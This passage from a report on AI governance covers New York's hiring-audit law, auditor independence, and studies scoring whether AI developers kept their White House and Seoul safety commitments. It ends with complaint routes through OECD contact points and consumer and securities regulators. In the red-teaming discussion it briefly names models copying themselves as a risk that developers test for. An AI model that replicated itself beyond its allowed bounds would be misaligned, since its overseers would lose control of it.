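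On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assigned the unknown applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still too high for a reader to be sure a published ratio is right.

The data that the law allows also caused problems. An auditor can combine records from several employers, so the audit a company posts on its website may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. Airline JetBlue, drug maker Pfizer and two other companies appear to have posted results from the same analysis. When there are too few real records, auditors can use test data. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which can satisfy the law but reveals nothing about the tool.

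The city has done little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employment website Employsome reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that 75% of the state's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

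Using audits to make guidelines binding could run into the same problems as New York's law. The law named a measure and required an independent examiner, which is more than the OECD, UNESCO or the G7 did, but it let employers decide whether it applied to them and set no limit on bias. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require companies to submit audits to a public register in a standard format and keep old audits available. This would make missing and altered audits easier to spot.

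### Who pays the auditors, and who checks them

An auditor is not meaningfully independent if an unfavourable report would lose it the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. AI auditing could easily have the same problem, because there are few leading developers and each can choose its auditor and withdraw access. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor of hiring tools awarded "passes" even where most applicants' data was missing, and they found no published case in which it had failed a tool. The lack of published failures is suspicious but not conclusive, because an employer could stop using a tool that failed and never publish the audit.

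Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings and that auditors should disclose financial ties. They also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people who move between developers and auditors wait before auditing their former employer. In other fields, auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to independence. The AI market may be too small for auditors to stay under that limit, so for AAL-3 the proposal requires payment from a source other than the developer. For example, a regulator could charge developers a levy and appoint the auditors.

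Long visits create a different kind of dependence. Krywko reports Chiodo's worry that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But auditors who stay outside the company see much less. Rotating the auditors, or having a second team outside the company review their conclusions, might reduce the problem while preserving their access.

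OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over what independent auditors published, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. The companies say they need to protect confidential information. This concern is legitimate, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of what is confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and a redacted one to the public. A regulator with the full report could check whether the company had removed secrets or embarrassing findings.

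Someone must also decide who is qualified to audit. Accreditation bodies do this for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but no equivalent body oversees audits of the most capable models, and there is no agreed standard for those audits. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

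Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise just by signing a contract. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs an assessment firm, asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but a pledge to hire an auditor does mean little if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

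Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Under the *Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed organisations would assess the very largest developers. They would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate to control catastrophic risks, which the bill defines partly as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The bill would therefore not require them to check whether a hiring tool was fair.

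## Do companies keep the promises they have made?

AI companies have kept many of their public promises at least in part, but outsiders can usually confirm this only when the promise was to publish something. Because there are few independent audits, researchers have mostly scored companies on what they disclose. The best evidence is about promises companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, which overlap heavily with the G7 Code.

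### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and cannot do. Much of this reappeared in the G7 Code in October 2023.

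Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a passage of the original text, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently answered the 30 questions for each company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

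Wang and colleagues gave one point for red-teaming that covers every risk the White House named, including weapons, hacking, tool use, models that copy themselves, and bias. Amazon described repeated red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but it got no point because the researchers found no evidence that it tested for self-copying or tool use. Anthropic got the point for describing tests on national security, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on trust and safety. The published reason for this point doesn't mention self-copying or tool use either, although the researchers note elsewhere that Anthropic had reported tests of autonomous replication. Another scorer could reasonably have treated the two companies alike. Readers can spot such problems because the researchers published a reason for every score.

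The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%) and Apple came last with four (13.3%).

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they make no such models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
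| Research on risks to society | 55% | Vague wording, such as "protecting children" |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All 16 got a point for joining a US government consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every named risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
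| Protecting model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, rather than 23%, and says 11 companies scored zero. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero but the detailed tables give it full marks. The overall average of 53.3% matches the tables, so 23% is probably the corrected figure. With either figure, this commitment had the least public evidence behind it.

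The automatic marks for watermarking raise the overall result slightly. If the eight companies without audio or image models were scored only on the other 26 questions, the average for all 16 would fall to just under 50%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, partly because the commitments were narrower than the scoring. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model under either version. A company whose models were less powerful than the leading ones could argue that the commitments didn't require it to publish a safety report.

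The researchers were generous elsewhere too, giving Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But they rejected some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce said its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, fulfilled the promise on outside reporting, but the company did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

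### A survey of companies that mostly use AI

The AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO, covers far more companies in less depth. Their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model extracted answers from the companies' annual reports, policies and websites, recording only those that were explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

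The review found that 43.7% of the companies had published an AI strategy or guidelines and 40% reported oversight by a board or committee. Only 13% said they followed a named governance framework. (One graphic gives 28.7%, but the text uses 13% throughout.) UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation calls for impact assessments and human oversight, but about 72% of the companies reported no impact assessment of any kind, and 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.

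Even the 13% overstates how many companies have voluntarily adopted international guidelines. Among the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, which may only mean that they intend to obey the law.

These figures are weak evidence about leading developers. Most of the companies are in sectors such as energy, property and health care, and use AI that somebody else built. Only 355 are in information technology. In that sector, 26.6% named a framework, twice the overall rate, but the figure mixes developers with many other businesses, such as chip and hardware makers. The researchers also chose companies partly by stock-market value, which favours listed companies over private ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2025.

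The review is more informative about developers' customers. The OECD counts on these customers to influence developers by asking about risk. If seven in ten large companies publish no evidence that they have assessed AI's impact, their influence may be weak. But some of them may be asking hard questions in private, which a review of public documents would miss.

### What companies promised in Seoul

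At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. These commitments are easier to check than the White House commitments because they specify a document and a deadline.

Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies should also define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what happens when a model reaches one. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

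The companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. The text does not name anyone to judge whether a company has used these exceptions properly.

Four more companies signed later. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded additional signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. The table follows the list in METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

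| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

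Twelve of the 20 signatories published what they had promised. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in the week before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, shortly before the Paris meeting. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and released the final version in August.

Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised in Seoul to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had done so more than a year after the deadline, which makes these among the clearest broken promises on the public record. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give one to European regulators, but that would not fulfil its promise to publish.

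### Late reports and weaker thresholds

Companies and their critics also disagree about reports on individual models. xAI had said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. It published one in August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's final framework left out specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

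Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The wording of the commitments can support either side. Companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the commitments set no deadline, so a card published after millions of people have started using a model may still comply, even though it is much less useful to them by then.

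A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, giving "we will" a higher mark than "we may consider". The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

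The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers describe it as aspirational. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

Under the Seoul promise, companies agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yet every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because the company used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Many signatories therefore met the deadline with frameworks that fall short of what they promised.

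SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and they published quotations and reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. They read only the frameworks, and some companies have since replaced the versions they read.

### The ratings of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rates companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. This evidence included benchmark results, company documents, news reports and answers to its questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

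The table lists these grades next to the two earlier sets of scores. The columns measure different things, so Anthropic's drop from 80% to 34% does not mean its conduct got worse.

| Company | White House commitments, to December 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
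| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three groups of researchers relied heavily on documents the companies published. A company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well in all three assessments.

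The institute's index also rewards some things that are not safety practices. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company could reasonably object to losing credit for disagreeing with the institute.

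The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

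Revising a framework does not in itself break the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to change their approach if they explain why. Making a pause conditional on what competitors do is harder to defend. The companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and the text contains no exception for when a rival is about to release something similar. The argument for the change, that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, applied equally when the companies signed in May 2024.

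### Why a low score may only mean silence

Scores based on public documents cannot distinguish a company that does nothing to keep a promise from one that keeps it but publishes no evidence. Suppose ten of 16 companies protect their model weights well, but only five of the ten publish any evidence of it. The group would get the same result as if the other five did not protect their weights at all.

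This probably affected the White House scores. Apple scored zero on protecting weights, but such a secretive company is unlikely to let all its employees copy its models. It may have stayed silent because describing its defences in detail would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that at least one company had met each of their three criteria for weight security, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

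A study that relies on company documents without checking them can also overrate a company that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it. Stelling and colleagues concede that they may overrate such companies and underrate those with good practices but little documentation, and that nobody can tell the two apart without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute likewise assumes that official company reports are true, because it cannot check them.

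Asking companies directly helps a little. In reply to the institute's questionnaire, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Without that answer, readers could not have known whether OpenAI lacked such a rule or had not published it. However, only five of the nine companies replied. A company with something to hide can decline to answer or give a false answer, although a false public claim can have legal consequences.

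A company's silence is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish something. The most reliable findings are therefore that eight of 20 signatories had not published the promised framework when METR compiled its list, and that only five of 16 companies had publicly reported safety evaluations by the end of 2024. The low scores for model weight security and red-teaming are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor conduct.

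### Did signing change what companies did?

A company may have promised only what it already did, so even a perfect score would not show that the promise had any effect. For example, every company that signed the White House commitments reported its models' capabilities, but developers have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

The White House scores suggest that careful or well-resourced companies signed first. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months probably don't explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

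Inflection signed with the first group but scored only 36.7%, much like the weaker members of the second. The other six early signatories averaged 74.4%, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Size, staff and membership of the forum therefore seem to predict a company's score better than the date it signed. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether any company improved after signing.

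The Seoul commitments offer better evidence of an effect, because they set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first of these frameworks to September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had theirs before the commitments were made in May 2024, so the commitments did not prompt them. But nine other companies published frameworks after signing, several of them within days of the deadline, and it is very unlikely that all nine were about to do so anyway. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, have published no framework, but they are a poor comparison group because they are only two companies and, being Chinese, face different laws and commercial pressures.

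As with the G7 reports, binding law may explain later improvements, because the EU and California have since made safety frameworks a legal matter.

There is much less evidence that signing changed decisions about which models to build or release. The strongest evidence would be that a company held back a profitable model because it had crossed a published threshold. Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. That decision is consistent with what it promised in Seoul, but the company also had reason to fear lawsuits, government intervention and damage to its reputation if criminals used the model. An auditor with access to the records of that decision, and of similar ones from before May 2024, might be able to tell which reason mattered.

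## Where can someone complain when a developer ignores the guidelines?

No international body hears complaints that a developer has broken the OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation or the G7 Code. Even without an AI law, two older routes can give these texts some force. A government office called a National Contact Point can examine whether a company met the OECD's general standards for business, though it cannot fine the company or order it to do anything. A regulator can also act against a company that misled consumers or investors about the standards it follows, but it usually needs a specific claim it can show to be false.

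### The standards behind a complaint

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects including human rights, employment, the environment, consumer interests, corruption and tax. Companies are not legally required to follow them, but every government that has joined them must set up a National Contact Point (NCP) to promote them and handle complaints. There are NCPs in 52 countries, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

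The OECD added a chapter on human rights in 2011, the year the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Guiding Principles, which are also soft law, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights even where national law does not require it, and victims should be able to obtain a remedy. In practice, the Guiding Principles mainly call for due diligence, in which a company assesses its effects on human rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. The OECD uses the term in the same way but also applies the process to other subjects, such as the environment and corruption.

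The OECD's guidance on due diligence for AI, published on 19 February 2026 according to Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), has six steps. Companies should carry them out continuously, not one after another. For a developer, the OECD suggests measures such as these:

1. **Policies and management:** commit to the OECD AI Principles, put senior managers in charge, and set thresholds for low, medium and high risk.
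2. **Finding harms:** keep a register of AI systems, study incident reports and court cases, consult the people affected, and rank the risks.
3. **Stopping and preventing harm:** filter outputs, release a system in stages, turn away risky customers, or suspend the system.
4. **Tracking:** monitor the system in use and check whether the safeguards work.
5. **Communicating:** publish the main risks, how the company ranked them, and what it did about them.
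6. **Remedy:** restore people to their earlier position where possible, pay compensation, apologise, or shut the system down.

Companies rank risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can undo it.

A National Contact Point (NCP) judges a company against the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, so a complainant can't just allege a breach of the AI Principles. But the OECD says NCPs can use its AI guidance to inform their decisions. It also describes the AI Principles as outcomes against which companies should assess risk. A complainant could therefore argue that a developer failed in its due diligence because it never checked whether its system was fair.

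What a company owes the people harmed depends on its part in the harm. The table uses the OECD's own scenarios.

| Company's part | Scenario | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer trains a model on users' private data without properly telling them, and the model leaks the data | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| It contributes | A developer sells software that monitors workers to a company with a record of union busting, which uses it to dismiss suspected organisers | Stop contributing, remedy its share, and press the customer to change |
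| It is directly linked | A developer of a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer mental harm and get no support | Press the supplier to prevent and remedy the harm |

A contribution has to be substantial. In a variation on the second scenario, a university obtains the monitoring software for a study but also uses it on its own staff without their consent. The OECD says the developer did not substantially facilitate this, because the stated purpose was harmless and the customer was not an obvious risk. Developers of general-purpose models could often make the same argument, since they know little about most of their many customers. The argument would be weaker once they had been warned. The OECD notes that the cancer detector's developer could become a contributor if it kept buying from the supplier and did nothing.

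### The dispute over a general method

The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic", meaning that it describes a process without deciding which harms a company should put first. It says it chose this approach mainly because many other frameworks already describe the risks of AI and a fixed list would go out of date, and because companies face different risks and should each identify their own priorities.

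OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that helps people use the complaints system, was disappointed with the OECD's guidance. It says the guidance should have listed AI's harms to human rights, workers and the environment, with detailed examples, and addressed governments' use and possible misuse of AI. Developers would find it harder to tell an NCP that they had no reason to look for a harm if the guidance named it.

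Both criticisms are partly right, but the guidance has more substance than they suggest. The OECD lists uses that other frameworks treat as high-risk, including weapons development, credit scoring, predictive policing and border control. It also tells companies to avoid helping repress peaceful protest, and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. However, none of the scenarios in the table involves a police force or security service, although complaints about surveillance technology often do.

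TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, objects in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the OECD ignored the use of AI to undermine freedom of association. That objection is hard to reconcile with the scenario about dismissed union organisers. TUAC has a stronger case when it complains that the guidance does not acknowledge the importance of collective bargaining, a gap that ILO researchers had found in AI ethics guidelines generally.

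The OECD says its method fills gaps in other frameworks, particularly on remedy and on engagement with the people affected. Its own cross-references support the claim about remedy. It found provisions related to the method's first step in 18 other frameworks, but provisions related to remedy in only seven. Those seven do not include the EU's AI Act, the G7 Code or ISO/IEC 42001. OECD Watch agrees that these gaps exist but complains that the OECD did not point them out more plainly.

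### From filing to final statement

Anyone can complain about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the National Contact Point (NCP) of a country where the company is based or operates. NCPs do not take anonymous complaints, but complainants can ask for confidentiality, according to Accountability Console's *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines*. A company from a country without an NCP can also face a complaint. In 2025, for example, the French NCP ruled on a complaint against the fashion retailer Shein, which the OECD describes as Chinese-Singaporean. A Chinese AI developer with operations in France could presumably face a complaint too.

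A complaint about Uber shows how the process works when software makes decisions about people. In April 2021 a union of app-based drivers alleged that Uber had not done enough due diligence on drivers' safety, pay and working hours, or on the way it blocked and deactivated their accounts. The drivers worked in countries including Nigeria, India and Costa Rica. According to the OECD's record of the case, four National Contact Points (NCPs) agreed that the Dutch one should lead, partly because a Dutch Uber company signed contracts with many of the drivers.

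The NCP first decides whether to accept the complaint, which is not a ruling on whether it is true. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) lists the six criteria:

- who the complainant is and what interest they have in the matter
- whether the issue is material and substantiated
- whether the Guidelines cover the company
- whether the company's activities seem to be linked to the issue
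- how far other laws or proceedings limit what the NCP can contribute
- whether considering the issue would serve the Guidelines' purposes and effectiveness

The Australian complainant, a dismissed manager in the Philippines, failed on the last two after eight months. He had taken the same dispute to more than a dozen other bodies, and his claims kept changing. He once cited five paragraphs of a tax chapter that has only two. The examiner suspected that he had used generative AI without checking the results, but made no finding on this.

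Among cases that closed in 2025, NCPs had accepted 86% of complaints from non-governmental organisations but only 39% of those from individuals. A rejected job applicant would therefore be wise to get help from an experienced organisation.

If an NCP accepts a complaint, it offers mediation, which either side can refuse. Uber and the union both accepted the offer, but no mediation took place because they could not agree on the terms. The Dutch NCP then examined the complaint itself and found, in its final statement in May 2025, that Uber had fallen short on drivers' earnings, consultation with drivers, and deactivation. The deactivation process did not meet the Guidelines' standards for transparency, non-discrimination and effective complaints, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the alleged racial bias.

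The Uber case took just over four years. In 2025 the average concluded case took 29 months, more than twice the 12 to 14 months the OECD recommends. A developer could replace a model several times in that period.

NCPs closed 56 cases in 2025, of which they had accepted 30. Seven of the 30 ended in an agreement. In another seven, the NCP ruled that the company had not observed the Guidelines. Most of the rest ended with recommendations but no ruling, because many NCPs do not make rulings.

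### What complaints about technology have achieved

Few complaints have concerned AI directly, and none of the best-documented ones is against the developer of a leading AI model. NCPs received a record 120 complaints in 2025, 13 of them about the information and communication sector, which includes telephone operators and social media as well as AI companies.

The Uber ruling is the clearest example of an NCP applying the Guidelines to automated decisions. The NCP made recommendations on transparency, a complaints process and a living wage, but did not order Uber to reinstate or compensate anyone. CNIL's *Automated decisions* describes a separate case, in which the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026 over automated deactivations. The authority was enforcing the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions and allows large fines.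 Uber calls the fine disproportionate and denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a wire report carried by Euronext.

In February 2013 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the UK NCP that Gamma International had supplied spyware to Bahrain, whose authorities used such products against dissidents, according to Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)*. In December 2014 the NCP ruled that Gamma had acted inconsistently with the Guidelines, although it could not verify the sale. It recommended better due diligence and co-operation with victims of misuse. When the NCP asked about progress a year later, Gamma did not reply. The NCP concluded in its *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)".

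Other complaints have stalled. In December 2021, 16 Rohingya complainants told the Irish NCP that Facebook had failed to stop the military and others in Myanmar from using its platform to incite violence in 2017. The Irish NCP passed the case to the US NCP in June 2022. OECD Watch's case database still lists it as "Filed", though the entry may be out of date.

Mediation had some success in a complaint about the telecommunications company Telenor, which sold its business in Myanmar after the 2021 coup. Campaigners feared for customers whose data the new owner would hold. The two sides signed a memorandum agreeing to an independent study and to explore a fund or service to help people at digital risk, but later talks broke down. In December 2025 the Norwegian NCP found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient and recommended that the company keep working on help for those at risk.

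There is even less evidence on data work. In April 2020, unions complained to the French National Contact Point (NCP) about Teleperformance, an outsourcing company whose services include content moderation. The NCP recommended stronger due diligence on workers' right to organise. The complaint concerned pandemic safety and union rights, so it does not show how an NCP would treat data labelling for AI.

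### What follows from a negative finding

An NCP's main power is to publish its conclusions. The UK NCP warned that Gamma's silence would probably expose it to more complaints and to "negative assumptions from stakeholders". Gamma had stopped actively trading by then and had little reputation left to protect, so it had less to lose than a developer that wants government contracts and new investors.

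Some governments add their own consequences. Canada can withdraw diplomatic support for a company's business abroad if the company refuses to take part in the process, and its NCP applied this policy to the mining company China Gold in 2015. This would worry a developer that relies on its embassy to win contracts, but not one that sells mainly over the internet.

NCPs often fail to check what happens after a case closes. Sixteen cases that closed in 2024 had plans for follow-up, but NCPs reported following up on only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of those six and none in another two, and the NCP drew no conclusion in the rest. A finding can have a delayed effect. In 2022 the UK NCP ruled against Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar producers, over abuses in Cambodia. The two sides resumed talks in January 2025 and later reached an agreement.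 The ruling may have helped, but three years of other pressure may have mattered more.

### False claims and American consumer law

A complainant can also report a company to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for misleading consumers about its conduct. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in American commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

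Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release to see whether it helps with biological weapons. If nobody tested the latest model, the FTC could show that the claim was false and argue that customers relied on it. If the developer claimed only to "support the OECD AI Principles", that would be much harder to disprove, because the developer could point to a policy, a training course or a donation to research.

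The FTC's cases on AI have mostly concerned what a product can do.

| Company | Claim | FTC's allegation | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | The company lacked evidence for this | A ban on unsupported claims, but no payment |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines | The tool did not do this | $1 million |
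| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | A ban on unsupported claims, but no payment |

The FTC announced the IntelliVision settlement in December 2024 and the other two in 2025. The accessiBe case most resembles a false claim about following ethical guidelines, because the company named a published set of voluntary guidelines with criteria that an expert could check. The OECD Principles have no such criteria. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

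The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It can obtain an order against the company, then seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. Members of the public can report a company to the FTC but cannot sue under section 5, although many states' consumer laws let them sue.

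### The European rule on codes of conduct

In the EU, a company misleads consumers under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive if it breaks a commitment in a voluntary code it has agreed to be bound by. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, "not aspirational", and the company must have indicated in its marketing or other dealings with consumers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to change an average consumer's decision, for example to buy a subscription.

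The main guidelines would have difficulty meeting this test. Companies do not sign the OECD Principles, and publishing a report under the G7 framework is not clearly an undertaking to be bound by the Code. Even if it were, a promise to test for certain risks "as appropriate" is not very firm. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much firmer, but a consumer authority would still have to show that a company had told customers about it and that it mattered to them. The rule also does not protect businesses, so a bank that bought a model because of such a promise would need to rely on its contract or other law.

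A company's false claim to have signed a code is easier to prove, because the Directive bans such claims outright and does not require proof of any effect on consumers.

No AI developer appears to have lost a case under Article 6(2)(b). Consumer authorities have used other parts of the law instead. For example, Italy's competition authority investigated whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had adequately warned users that its chatbot could present false information as fact. The authority did not need to show that DeepSeek had broken a code, and it closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

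### Claims made to investors

When a company misleads investors, they can complain to a financial regulator, and shareholders can sue. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used clients' data to improve its predictions when it did not. The SEC could check that claim against the company's own systems.

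General statements about ethics are much harder to use as grounds for a complaint. In 2017 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholders' suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking its code of conduct. The company had promoted the code publicly, but the court treated it as a set of aims rather than a guarantee that everyone would follow it. A developer could make the same defence if shareholders sued over a pledge to build AI responsibly.

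Amnesty International (2025) published a complaint to the SEC that is meant to avoid this problem. It concerns the same violence as the Rohingya complaint to the Irish NCP, but compares what Meta allegedly knew from 2013 with specific documents the company gave investors between 2015 and 2018, starting with a proxy statement of 24 April 2015. Because the statements are dated, an investor or regulator can check them against what the company knew at the time.

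That comparison usually depends on evidence from inside the company. Regulators can demand internal documents once they open an investigation, but they first need a reason to suspect that a claim is false. That reason often comes from an employee, whose willingness to speak may depend on whether national law protects whistleblowers. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising only to act responsibly instead of publishing exact testing commitments, because a vague promise gives regulators almost nothing to hold against it.

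## How do national laws turn the guidelines into duties?

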